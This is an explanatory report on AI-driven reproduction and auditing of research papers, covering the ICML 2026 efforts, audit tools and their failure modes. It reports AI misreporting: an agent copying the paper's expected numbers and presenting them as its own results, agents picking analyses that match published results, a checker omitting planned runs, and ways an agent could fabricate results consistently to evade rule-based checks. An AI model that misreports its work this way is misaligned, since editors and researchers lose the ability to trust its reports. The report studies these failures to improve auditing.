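
Two projects tried to reproduce papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One was open to anyone with a coding agent, and the other was a company's audit of the conference's most prestigious papers.

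Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for participating agents, describes an open community project by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv. The project ran from 15 July to 2 August. Participants picked a paper, had an agent test its main claims, and published a logbook of the experiments, simplifications and failures. An automated judge then assessed the logbooks, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026).

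Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single logbook is not enough to discredit a paper.

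These percentages are hard to interpret because participants chose their own papers and the leaderboard credited verified claims, which probably led people to pick claims that were easy to confirm. The word "reproduction" also covered very different kinds of work. *Falsification logbook* marks all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning as false without running a model. It recalculates figures from the paper's own tables, as a careful reader could, and finds, for example, that a reported drop of 45% should be about 35%.

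Another entry, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave a hosted language model two attempts at each of ten mathematics problems and judged the outcome "directionally consistent" with the paper's claim. Part of that claim was about memory use, which such an experiment can't measure. The logbook does disclose how small the test was, and marks claims that need retraining or special hardware as inconclusive.

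Some of the falsifications were correct. Abid lists a faulty theorem about robustness, a mismatch between the loss function in a paper's theory and the one in its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that gives texts in a batch equal length. Authors confirmed several findings and began corrections. Other falsifications were wrong. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one after discovering that the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units, an error that can make a sound paper look wrong by a factor of a thousand.

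SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, audited all 168 papers that ICML had selected for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that only 104 of the 168 had public code, and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. SAI's system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the output with each claim. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight.

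程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same counts, 34 and eight, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. With either total, fewer than one in ten papers passed the 80% mark. 程 also writes that 58 papers could not be reproduced, which is 92 minus 34. Some of those 58 may have had a third of their claims confirmed, so "mostly not reproduced" would be fairer.

Many failures came from missing files, incompatible software versions and incomplete instructions. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since taken offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments as published. But SAI also found contradictions. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another had a table of scores from a judging model that appeared nowhere in its code.

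Full reproduction was also expensive. 机器之心 reports a median cost of about $8,900 per paper, with 17 papers above $100,000. At that median, reproducing every ICML submission would cost more than $200 million, though this estimate could be too high if oral papers need unusually large experiments. The STAI-X audit avoided such costs by limiting each check to half an hour and not fully reproducing 68 results.

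### Human papers as a baseline

People wrote most of the papers in these audits, probably often with some help from AI, and many still failed. Other recent audits of human research had similar results.

| Audit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iversen and colleagues | 100 random empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025 | 87 had code; for 8, the auditor located code for every result it traced |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 64 articles in *Psychological Science* | 58.2% fully reproducible from the final dataset, 28.4% from the raw data |
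| Schwartz and colleagues | 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals | Discrepancies flagged in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%) |

The first study examined the papers most like those that AI research systems write. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a language model to compare each paper with its code. The model flagged 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had code, a median of seven per paper. Eleven researchers assessed 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Most discrepancies involved incomplete code or code that differed from the paper's description.

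The psychology figures show that a check's result depends heavily on where it starts. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report on 67 independent human teams. When the teams started with the authors' final dataset, 9.0% of articles were not reproducible at all, compared with 37.3% when they started with the raw data. The difficult part was reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data, excluded participants and built their variables. An AI-written paper can likewise look much more reproducible when a rerun starts from saved results than when it starts from the beginning.

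In economics, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports that its workflow flagged a discrepancy in 78% of articles. This figure includes articles where the only discrepancy was in an appendix, so it is not the share of articles with wrong conclusions.

A failure rate for AI-written papers means little without human baselines like these. If 80% of such papers failed a rerun, that could be worse than, similar to or better than the rate for human papers, depending on what counted as a failure. A mismatch between paper and code is the most common integrity problem in *Into the Unknown* and one of the two most common in the NeurIPS sample. The problem may come from how machine learning researchers write papers in general, and AI research systems may have inherited it or made it worse.

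However, about half the submissions in *Into the Unknown* claimed work that the agent had not done. None of the three audits of human papers gives a comparable figure, though missing files could hide such cases in human papers too. In a fair comparison, the same auditor would check AI and human papers with equally complete files, and would count confirmed mismatches separately from failed runs.

### Records designed for checking

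Much of the work in these audits was finding the right file or command. Several research systems now organise their records so that a later auditor can skip this search.

XCIENTIST, a system built by Wang and colleagues, links each claim to stored evidence throughout a project. A database holds passages from the literature along with the methods, baselines and test conditions they describe. Before an experiment starts, the system writes a contract that specifies the inputs, the permitted changes, the required files and the tests the work must pass. One set of agents does the work and another inspects the output, and the system keeps failed checks and repairs in the record.

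The team audited claims by XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research tasks. It checked whether sources supported the ideas, whether the code matched the design, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. These are the combined counts:

| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) |
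| The AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) |

The clearest benefit of XCIENTIST was that an auditor could confirm or reject far more of its claims. The evidence that those claims were more accurate is weaker, because EvoScientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches. However, half of EvoScientist's claims could not be verified, so its true mismatch rate could be much higher. The XCIENTIST team was also assessing its own system, and it designed the audit around the kinds of links that the system stores.

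In one task, XCIENTIST developed a memory system for AI agents that raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391 while using 64.2% less text per question. For some components, the records contained no test with that component removed, so Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the whole system and not to any particular part.

In a different approach, a reviewer reruns a frozen copy of the work before the paper is finished. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to do the research and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to review it. The research agent must save its plans before running the experiments and provide one command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure. The agent then tags the draft, which fixes the version of every file, and the reviewer works on a copy.

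Once the files are frozen, the authors can't publish results from an older version of the code without leaving a trace, and a reviewer that edits a script to make it run can't alter the original. Using another company's model may also reduce shared blind spots, which were a weakness among the 936 agents because many of them ran on the same model families.

Fujimura reports all five consecutive runs of the final system, not only the best. The reviewer recomputed the results in every first draft and found problems with their interpretation, which the research agent then fixed. This shows that the procedure can be run on a laptop, but Fujimura did not compare it with review without the rerun or test it on planted errors, so its detection rate is unknown.

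The single command makes no new calls to language models, so it can't show whether a model would give the same answers again. The research agent also wrote the command itself and could leave out an experiment, as Claude Fable 5's checker left out four planned runs. The reviewer separately checks the plans against the results, which could catch such an omission if the plans are complete.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing the static paper with a package that machines can query. The package would have separate layers for the hypotheses and reasoning, the executable code, and the data, plus a graph of every step the agent took. The graph would be particularly useful for detecting post-hoc selection, as long as a program recorded the steps and the agent couldn't choose which ones to include.

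### What venues require

No major conference appears to require code or logs specifically for AI-written papers. STAI-X had the strictest rule among these examples, withholding publication until authors had resolved every problem that reviewers approved. The rule applied to all accepted papers, whether written by people or AI. It also allowed authors to declare that a result was only partly reproducible, or not reproducible at all, so it did not require them to release everything.

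NeurIPS still leaves code optional for ordinary submissions, but *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, previously a separate annual event, is now an official NeurIPS track with 16 accepted papers. The track rewards people who check published work but requires nothing new from the original researchers.

Rules about AI agents' records exist mainly in experimental settings. The ICML community effort required public traces of the agents' work for two of its special awards, best reproduction with human involvement and best falsification, and made them optional for everyone else. MoltJournal, a preprint server on which AI agents write and review the papers, records every submission, review and decision in a public log. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that software enforces MoltJournal's five rules without an editor-in-chief, and that reviewers come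 from different model families where possible.

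## How the checks themselves go wrong

STAI-X could exclude a paper from its proceedings over an unresolved problem, so authors could have lost a publication because of a mistaken flag. The opposite mistake, passing a faulty paper, harms whoever relies on the result. The two mistakes have different causes, and reducing one often increases the other.

### Models that did exist

In October 2025, Claude Code audited submission 284 to Agents4Science and concluded that outsiders could not reproduce its results because the models its code called (gpt-5, gpt-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) did not exist. But OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini that April and GPT-5 that August. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) had tested o3 and o4-mini by May, and one of the conference's AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.

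The audit report that Agents4Science published is dated 14 October but describes the models as missing "as of January 2025". A language model has little information about events after its training data ends, and this one apparently made the mistake because it treated the last months in that data as the present. It classed the problem as critical and told reviewers to ask whether the names were codenames or typing errors, although a web search would have settled the matter.

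The submission contains the code for BadScientist, the study mentioned earlier in which AI reviewers gave invented papers scores high enough for acceptance. Two of the audit's seven red flags are about code that invents results, even though the auditor acknowledged that this was the purpose of the study.

Other objections were sound. The package contained no results, only a link to an anonymous site, and it lacked the scripts that turned raw reviews into the paper's statistics. The overall rating might therefore have remained "high" after a correction. But an editor who knows that GPT-5 exists could easily dismiss the whole report, including the sound objections.

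### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026 a much larger audit drew similar criticism. Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, had used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for mistakes in published astrophysics papers and announced 872 major errors. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, argues that many of these are the model's own mistakes, which specialists could spot quickly.

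The announcement mentioned 50,000 audited papers, but most were only screened for warning signs such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and the screening found very little. The 872 major errors come from 659 papers that the model examined in detail, starting with the 200 most cited. That is an average of 1.3 per paper, so either the field's best-known papers contain many serious errors or the model counted minor errors as major.

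Durrett is a computer scientist who works with astronomers. His colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first flag on the list concerned a 2015 paper that simulates how the mass of galaxies relates to their heavy-element content. According to the flag, the simulations matched observations only because the comparison mixed different calibrations, the formulas that convert measured light into chemical content.

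Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. He found the model's proposed correction barely readable. The correction relied heavily on a single calibration, which the field generally avoids doing because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the original claim, since he co-wrote one of the papers that criticise it.

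Handmer does not seem to have replied publicly to Durrett. A few flags, chosen because a specialist happened to know the papers, can't show what share of the 872 flags is wrong. Specialists could settle most of the dispute by judging a random sample of 100 flags, which would give the share of real errors to within about ten percentage points.

A smaller experiment in mathematics went better. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and all five did contain mistakes, including one in a proof he had co-written. But five is a small sample, and a tool that was right only 60% of the time would still get all five right about once in 13 attempts.

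The precision of the GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* is better established. Human experts confirmed 263 of its 316 flags, or 83.2%. The other 53 average nearly one false positive per paper.

Part of the variation probably comes from what the auditor has to decide. FabScore had a precision of 98.6% when comparing numbers with code and files, where the evidence is usually clear. Two mathematicians can also normally agree on whether a proof has a gap. But whether a simulation "matches" observations is a matter of degree, and a model can report a reasonable difference of opinion as an error.

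### When the checker is what failed

A rerun may fail because of the auditor's limits rather than a problem with the paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark that separates the two causes. It contains 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. For 211 of them, the team had run the papers' code by hand three times and got identical results each time, so a failure on one of these tasks is due to the agent. The other ten can't be completed because data or code are missing.

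Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, gave the right answer to 93.4% of all tasks. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% right and produced no answer for 17.8%. It often got stuck on missing software packages or on file paths that existed only on the original authors' computers. An editor who treated every wrong or missing answer as a failed reproduction would have rejected about 40% of the sound results using Codex and about 7% using Claude Code.

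*REPRO-Bench* (2025) reports that two older agents concluded that data were missing without having searched the files they had received. In the ICML project, a mix-up of units led to a false claim that the organisers later withdrew.

### A rerun repeats the authors' bug

Faulty work can also pass a check that the auditor carried out perfectly. Brodeur et al. (2026), in *Nature*, audited 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals. About 85% were computationally reproducible, but 26 articles contained substantive coding errors. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in the World Bank blog post *AI is writing more research code*, list duplicate observations, wrongly coded treatment variables, and statistical models that differed from those in the papers among these errors. The count excludes minor problems such as missing packages and broken file paths, according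 to *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, an earlier version of the study.

About 16 of the 110 articles did not fully reproduce, and 26 had substantive coding errors. Even if all 16 were among those 26, about ten articles would have reproduced despite a substantive error in their code, and the true number is probably higher.

As with the buggy metric described earlier, a rerun only repeats the program's instructions. Take a hypothetical trial that offers training to 20 of 40 villages and surveys 25 households in each. Households in one village resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 unrelated households would. If the correlation between two households in the same village is 0.1, the correct standard error is larger than the naive one by a factor of

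√(1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 1.84

The paper describes an analysis that allows for this, but the code doesn't. The program reports an effect 2.6 standard errors from zero, which looks statistically significant. The correct figure is 2.6 / 1.84, or 1.4, which falls short of the usual threshold of about 2. Anyone who reruns the program gets exactly the same wrong figure.

Singh and colleagues give examples of errors that don't cause a crash. In one, a comment in the code names one type of standard error but the program computes another. In the second, a command deletes duplicate records by keeping whichever comes first. The third is a many-to-many merge, which can pair up the wrong records. The merge can also give results that change between runs, so a rerun might expose it by luck, but someone has to read the code to find the other two.

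Letting an AI agent run its own code doesn't remove such errors either. Singh and colleagues cite a benchmark of econometric tasks in which agents got 79% right without running their code and 97% when they could run and revise it. In every remaining failure, the code ran but returned wrong numbers. The World Bank team has therefore turned its checklists for human code reviewers into instructions for an agent that only reads. The agent found all three errors above in a small, made-up package that the team had built to contain them. This shows that the instructions work as intended, but not how many errors the agent would find in real projects.

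A coding error does not always overturn a conclusion. Brodeur reports that when the auditors of the 110 articles varied the analyses in reasonable ways, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published one. The other 28% lost significance or changed direction. An estimate can come from correct code, reproduce exactly, and still depend on one choice among several defensible ones.

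Reanalyses can also suffer from post-hoc selection, as when a checker tries many variants and reports only those in which the effect vanishes. The Institute for Replication, which coordinates teams of checkers, tells them that their goal is not to show that results fail. Teams with more experience found results to be less robust, so the verdict depends partly on who does the checking. These teams may know better where to look for problems, or they may be harsher.

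### Copying the answer from the paper

Giving an auditor the paper can stop it from being independent. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their test with the original PDF added to the files. Claude Code's accuracy rose slightly, from 93.4% to 94.5%, and Codex's from 62.1% to 65.4%. But on the ten impossible tasks, where the right answer is that the result can't be reproduced, Claude Code fell from 100% to 63.3% and Codex from 100% to 90.0%.

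Each agent attempted those ten tasks three times, so Claude Code went wrong in 11 of 30 attempts. When the materials were missing, it tended to copy the expected number from the paper and report it as its own result. An editor would have counted those answers as successful reproductions. Ten tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens in general, but they show that an auditor whose number matches the paper's also has to show the run that produced it.

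Alizadeh and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions could lead agents to choose whichever analysis matched the published result. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* describes a related weakness in an AI assistant that compares NeurIPS authors' checklist answers with their manuscripts. Rewriting the checklist explanations made the assistant's verdicts more favourable, although the manuscripts had not changed.

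One remedy is to have the agent run the code and save the output before it sees the paper. But the paper helps a weaker agent find its way through badly organised files. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks without the PDF and 12.2% with it. Blanking out the reported numbers in the PDF might keep most of that benefit without giving away the answers.

### How often an automated auditor is right

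*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured missed faults and false alarms together in tests of a system called CrossAudit. The paper's author, Zhaohe Dong, is an independent researcher and not the Dong of the STAI-X audit. CrossAudit first runs rule-based checks, such as whether every number in a report matches the file it cites. A language model then reads everything and decides whether to block the work, which was produced by a model from a different company. In these studies, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the work and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was the main auditor.

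Dong set the hypotheses and analysis for three science studies before running them, and no language model decided which items were faulty. In the table, an item counts as flagged if the model reported a problem with it in any reading.

| Material | Source of the right answer | Auditor | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with the whole problem as the task | Scientists' numeric tests | Model, 8 readings | 87.7% of 81 | 68.7% of 150 |
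| Code, with one step as the task | Scientists' numeric tests | Model, 8 readings | 72.8% of 81 | 36.0% of 150 |
| Code, with one step as the task | Scientists' numeric tests | Model, 1 reading | 61.7% of 81 | 19.8% of 150 |
| Reported results, all faults | Running the program | Rules | 49 of 74 | 0 of 74 |
| Reported results, consistent fabrications | Running the program | Model, 4 readings | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
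| Data tables | Faults inserted on purpose | Rules | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| Data tables | Faults inserted on purpose | Model, 4 readings | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Data tables | Faults inserted on purpose | Rules and model together | 112 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The code came from SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems from 16 scientific subfields into steps, each with numeric tests written by scientists. The auditor received the description of a step and the program written for it, but not the tests. At first, its instructions presented the whole research problem as the task. It flagged more than two-thirds of the sound programs, in some cases objecting that a single step did not solve the whole problem. Dong then named the single step as the task and marked the rest as background. False alarms on the same programs fell by almost half. Recall also fell by about 15 points, although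 the evidence for that drop is weaker.

Reading the code eight times instead of once finds more faults but raises more false alarms. If one program in five is faulty, about 24% of the auditor's flags would be right when its task is the whole problem. Naming the step in the task raises that to 34%, and reading the code only once raises it to 44%, though a single reading misses 38% of the faulty programs. The best setting depends on whether a missed fault or a false alarm is worse.

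For the study of reported results, Dong turned 74 correct programs into small research packages, each with a run log, a results file and a report, and made a clean and a faulty version of each. In 49 of the faulty versions, the files contradicted each other, and the rules found all of them. In the other 25, Dong had written the same wrong number, either 1,000 times too large or 5% off, in the log, the results file and the report. The rules found none of these because the three files agreed.

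The model flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated that a measure of the difference between two distributions should be 1, where the report had 1,000. Two of the flags rested on wrong calculations, so it had a sound reason for 21. This worked because the programs were small enough to follow by hand, and a model can't calculate the outcome of a week of training that way.

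Rerunning the programs missed four faults, because of how the comparison handled very small numbers. The standard function that Dong used treats a and b as equal if

|a − b| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × |b|

If the true result is 2 × 10⁻¹² and the report gives 2 × 10⁻⁹, the report is wrong by a factor of 1,000. But the two numbers differ by only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the function accepts them as equal. An auditor needs to choose a tolerance that suits the quantity.

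The model also flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly clean packages. Eight of those flags were correct, because Dong's construction had left real defects in the packages, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation. The other four were mistakes, so the model's false positive rate was closer to 5% than to 16%.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong, and in most cases the grader, the reference solution or the question was at fault. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on one set of questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, partly because the reviewers could drop flawed questions. SciCode has faulty tests too, so some of the programs Dong counted as defective may be correct.

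The third study used four tables of physical measurements, such as the strength of concrete, cut into pieces of 120 rows. Each piece came with a card explaining its columns. Half the pieces contained one fault, such as mixed units, swapped columns or duplicated rows. The rules, written from the cards before the test items existed, did better than the model overall, but each found faults that the other missed. For example, the model detected that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6. It missed the fault in all 20 pieces with duplicated rows and all 20 with a shuffled outcome column. Finding those faults requires comparing many rows.

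The results also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables, and for at least 48 of them it made a claim that the file contradicted, such as a wrong number of rows.

Dong also tested the auditor on short general-purpose programs whose bugs one set of tests had missed. In eight readings, the auditor found 30.0% of the faulty programs and flagged 16.0% of the sound ones. Telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the detection rate by about 31 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by about 21.

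Many of the bugs that the auditor missed were only arguably bugs, because the written task didn't specify what the program should do. Three families of models failed to flag 57 faulty programs, and two models that rated these cases found this problem in 44 of them. A vaguely written paper causes the same difficulty, since an auditor can't find a mismatch with a description that would fit almost any code.

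These rates should not be applied directly to real papers. The packages and tables were small, one weak model wrote all the programs, and Dong inserted the faults in the results and data. No human rated anything, so models also judged which flags were sound.

### What complete files leave open

Even an auditor who makes no mistakes can only compare a study with its records, and can't tell from them whether the question was worth asking or the experiments were a good way to answer it.

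Recognizing an unsuitable comparison also takes knowledge of the field. The files may show that an agent tried 200 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, but not whether the baseline needed more tuning or was the right baseline at all. Torrey's objection to the astrophysics audit drew on his knowledge of how much weight specialists put on a single calibration.

Checking the files against a plan written in advance can reveal runs that the agent skipped, but not experiments that nobody thought of. For example, a paper on a new training method might never test whether training the old model for longer gives the same gain. An expert may ask for that test after reading the abstract, while an auditor would find every planned run present and correct.

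The log may be incomplete, and an agent that deletes failed runs can leave a consistent set of files behind. Dong warns that someone could evade rule-based checks by fabricating results consistently. The best protection is a record that the agent can't edit, such as the bill for computing time. If the files account for 40 hours and the bill shows 400, some work is missing from the files, although the bill won't show what it was.

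Some experiments are too expensive to repeat, or depend on private data or on models that a company has withdrawn. In such cases STAI-X accepted a demonstration on synthetic data, which shows that the code runs but doesn't confirm the reported number. If researchers release the trained model, an auditor can at least test it again, but can't tell from that whether test data leaked into its training. Cost is sometimes avoidable. In 496 economics articles, Schwartz and colleagues found ways to speed up a calculation by more than a factor of ten, with similar or better accuracy. A new implementation also partly checks the old one, which a rerun does not.

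Experts in the field therefore still have to judge the question, the comparison and the missing experiments. They also have to confirm a serious flag before anyone acts on it and decide how much a confirmed discrepancy matters, since even two strong AI judges disagreed on 8 of 30 submissions in *Into the Unknown*. For this reason, the World Bank team's reviewing agent offers to fix mechanical errors once a researcher approves, but lets the researcher decide matters such as how to define the sample or which model to use.

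What experts are shown can sway their judgment, as it did for the agents in SocSci-Repro-Bench. A sensible precaution is for the expert to read the paper's main claim and write down which experiments would support it before opening the files to see which of those experiments the agent ran.
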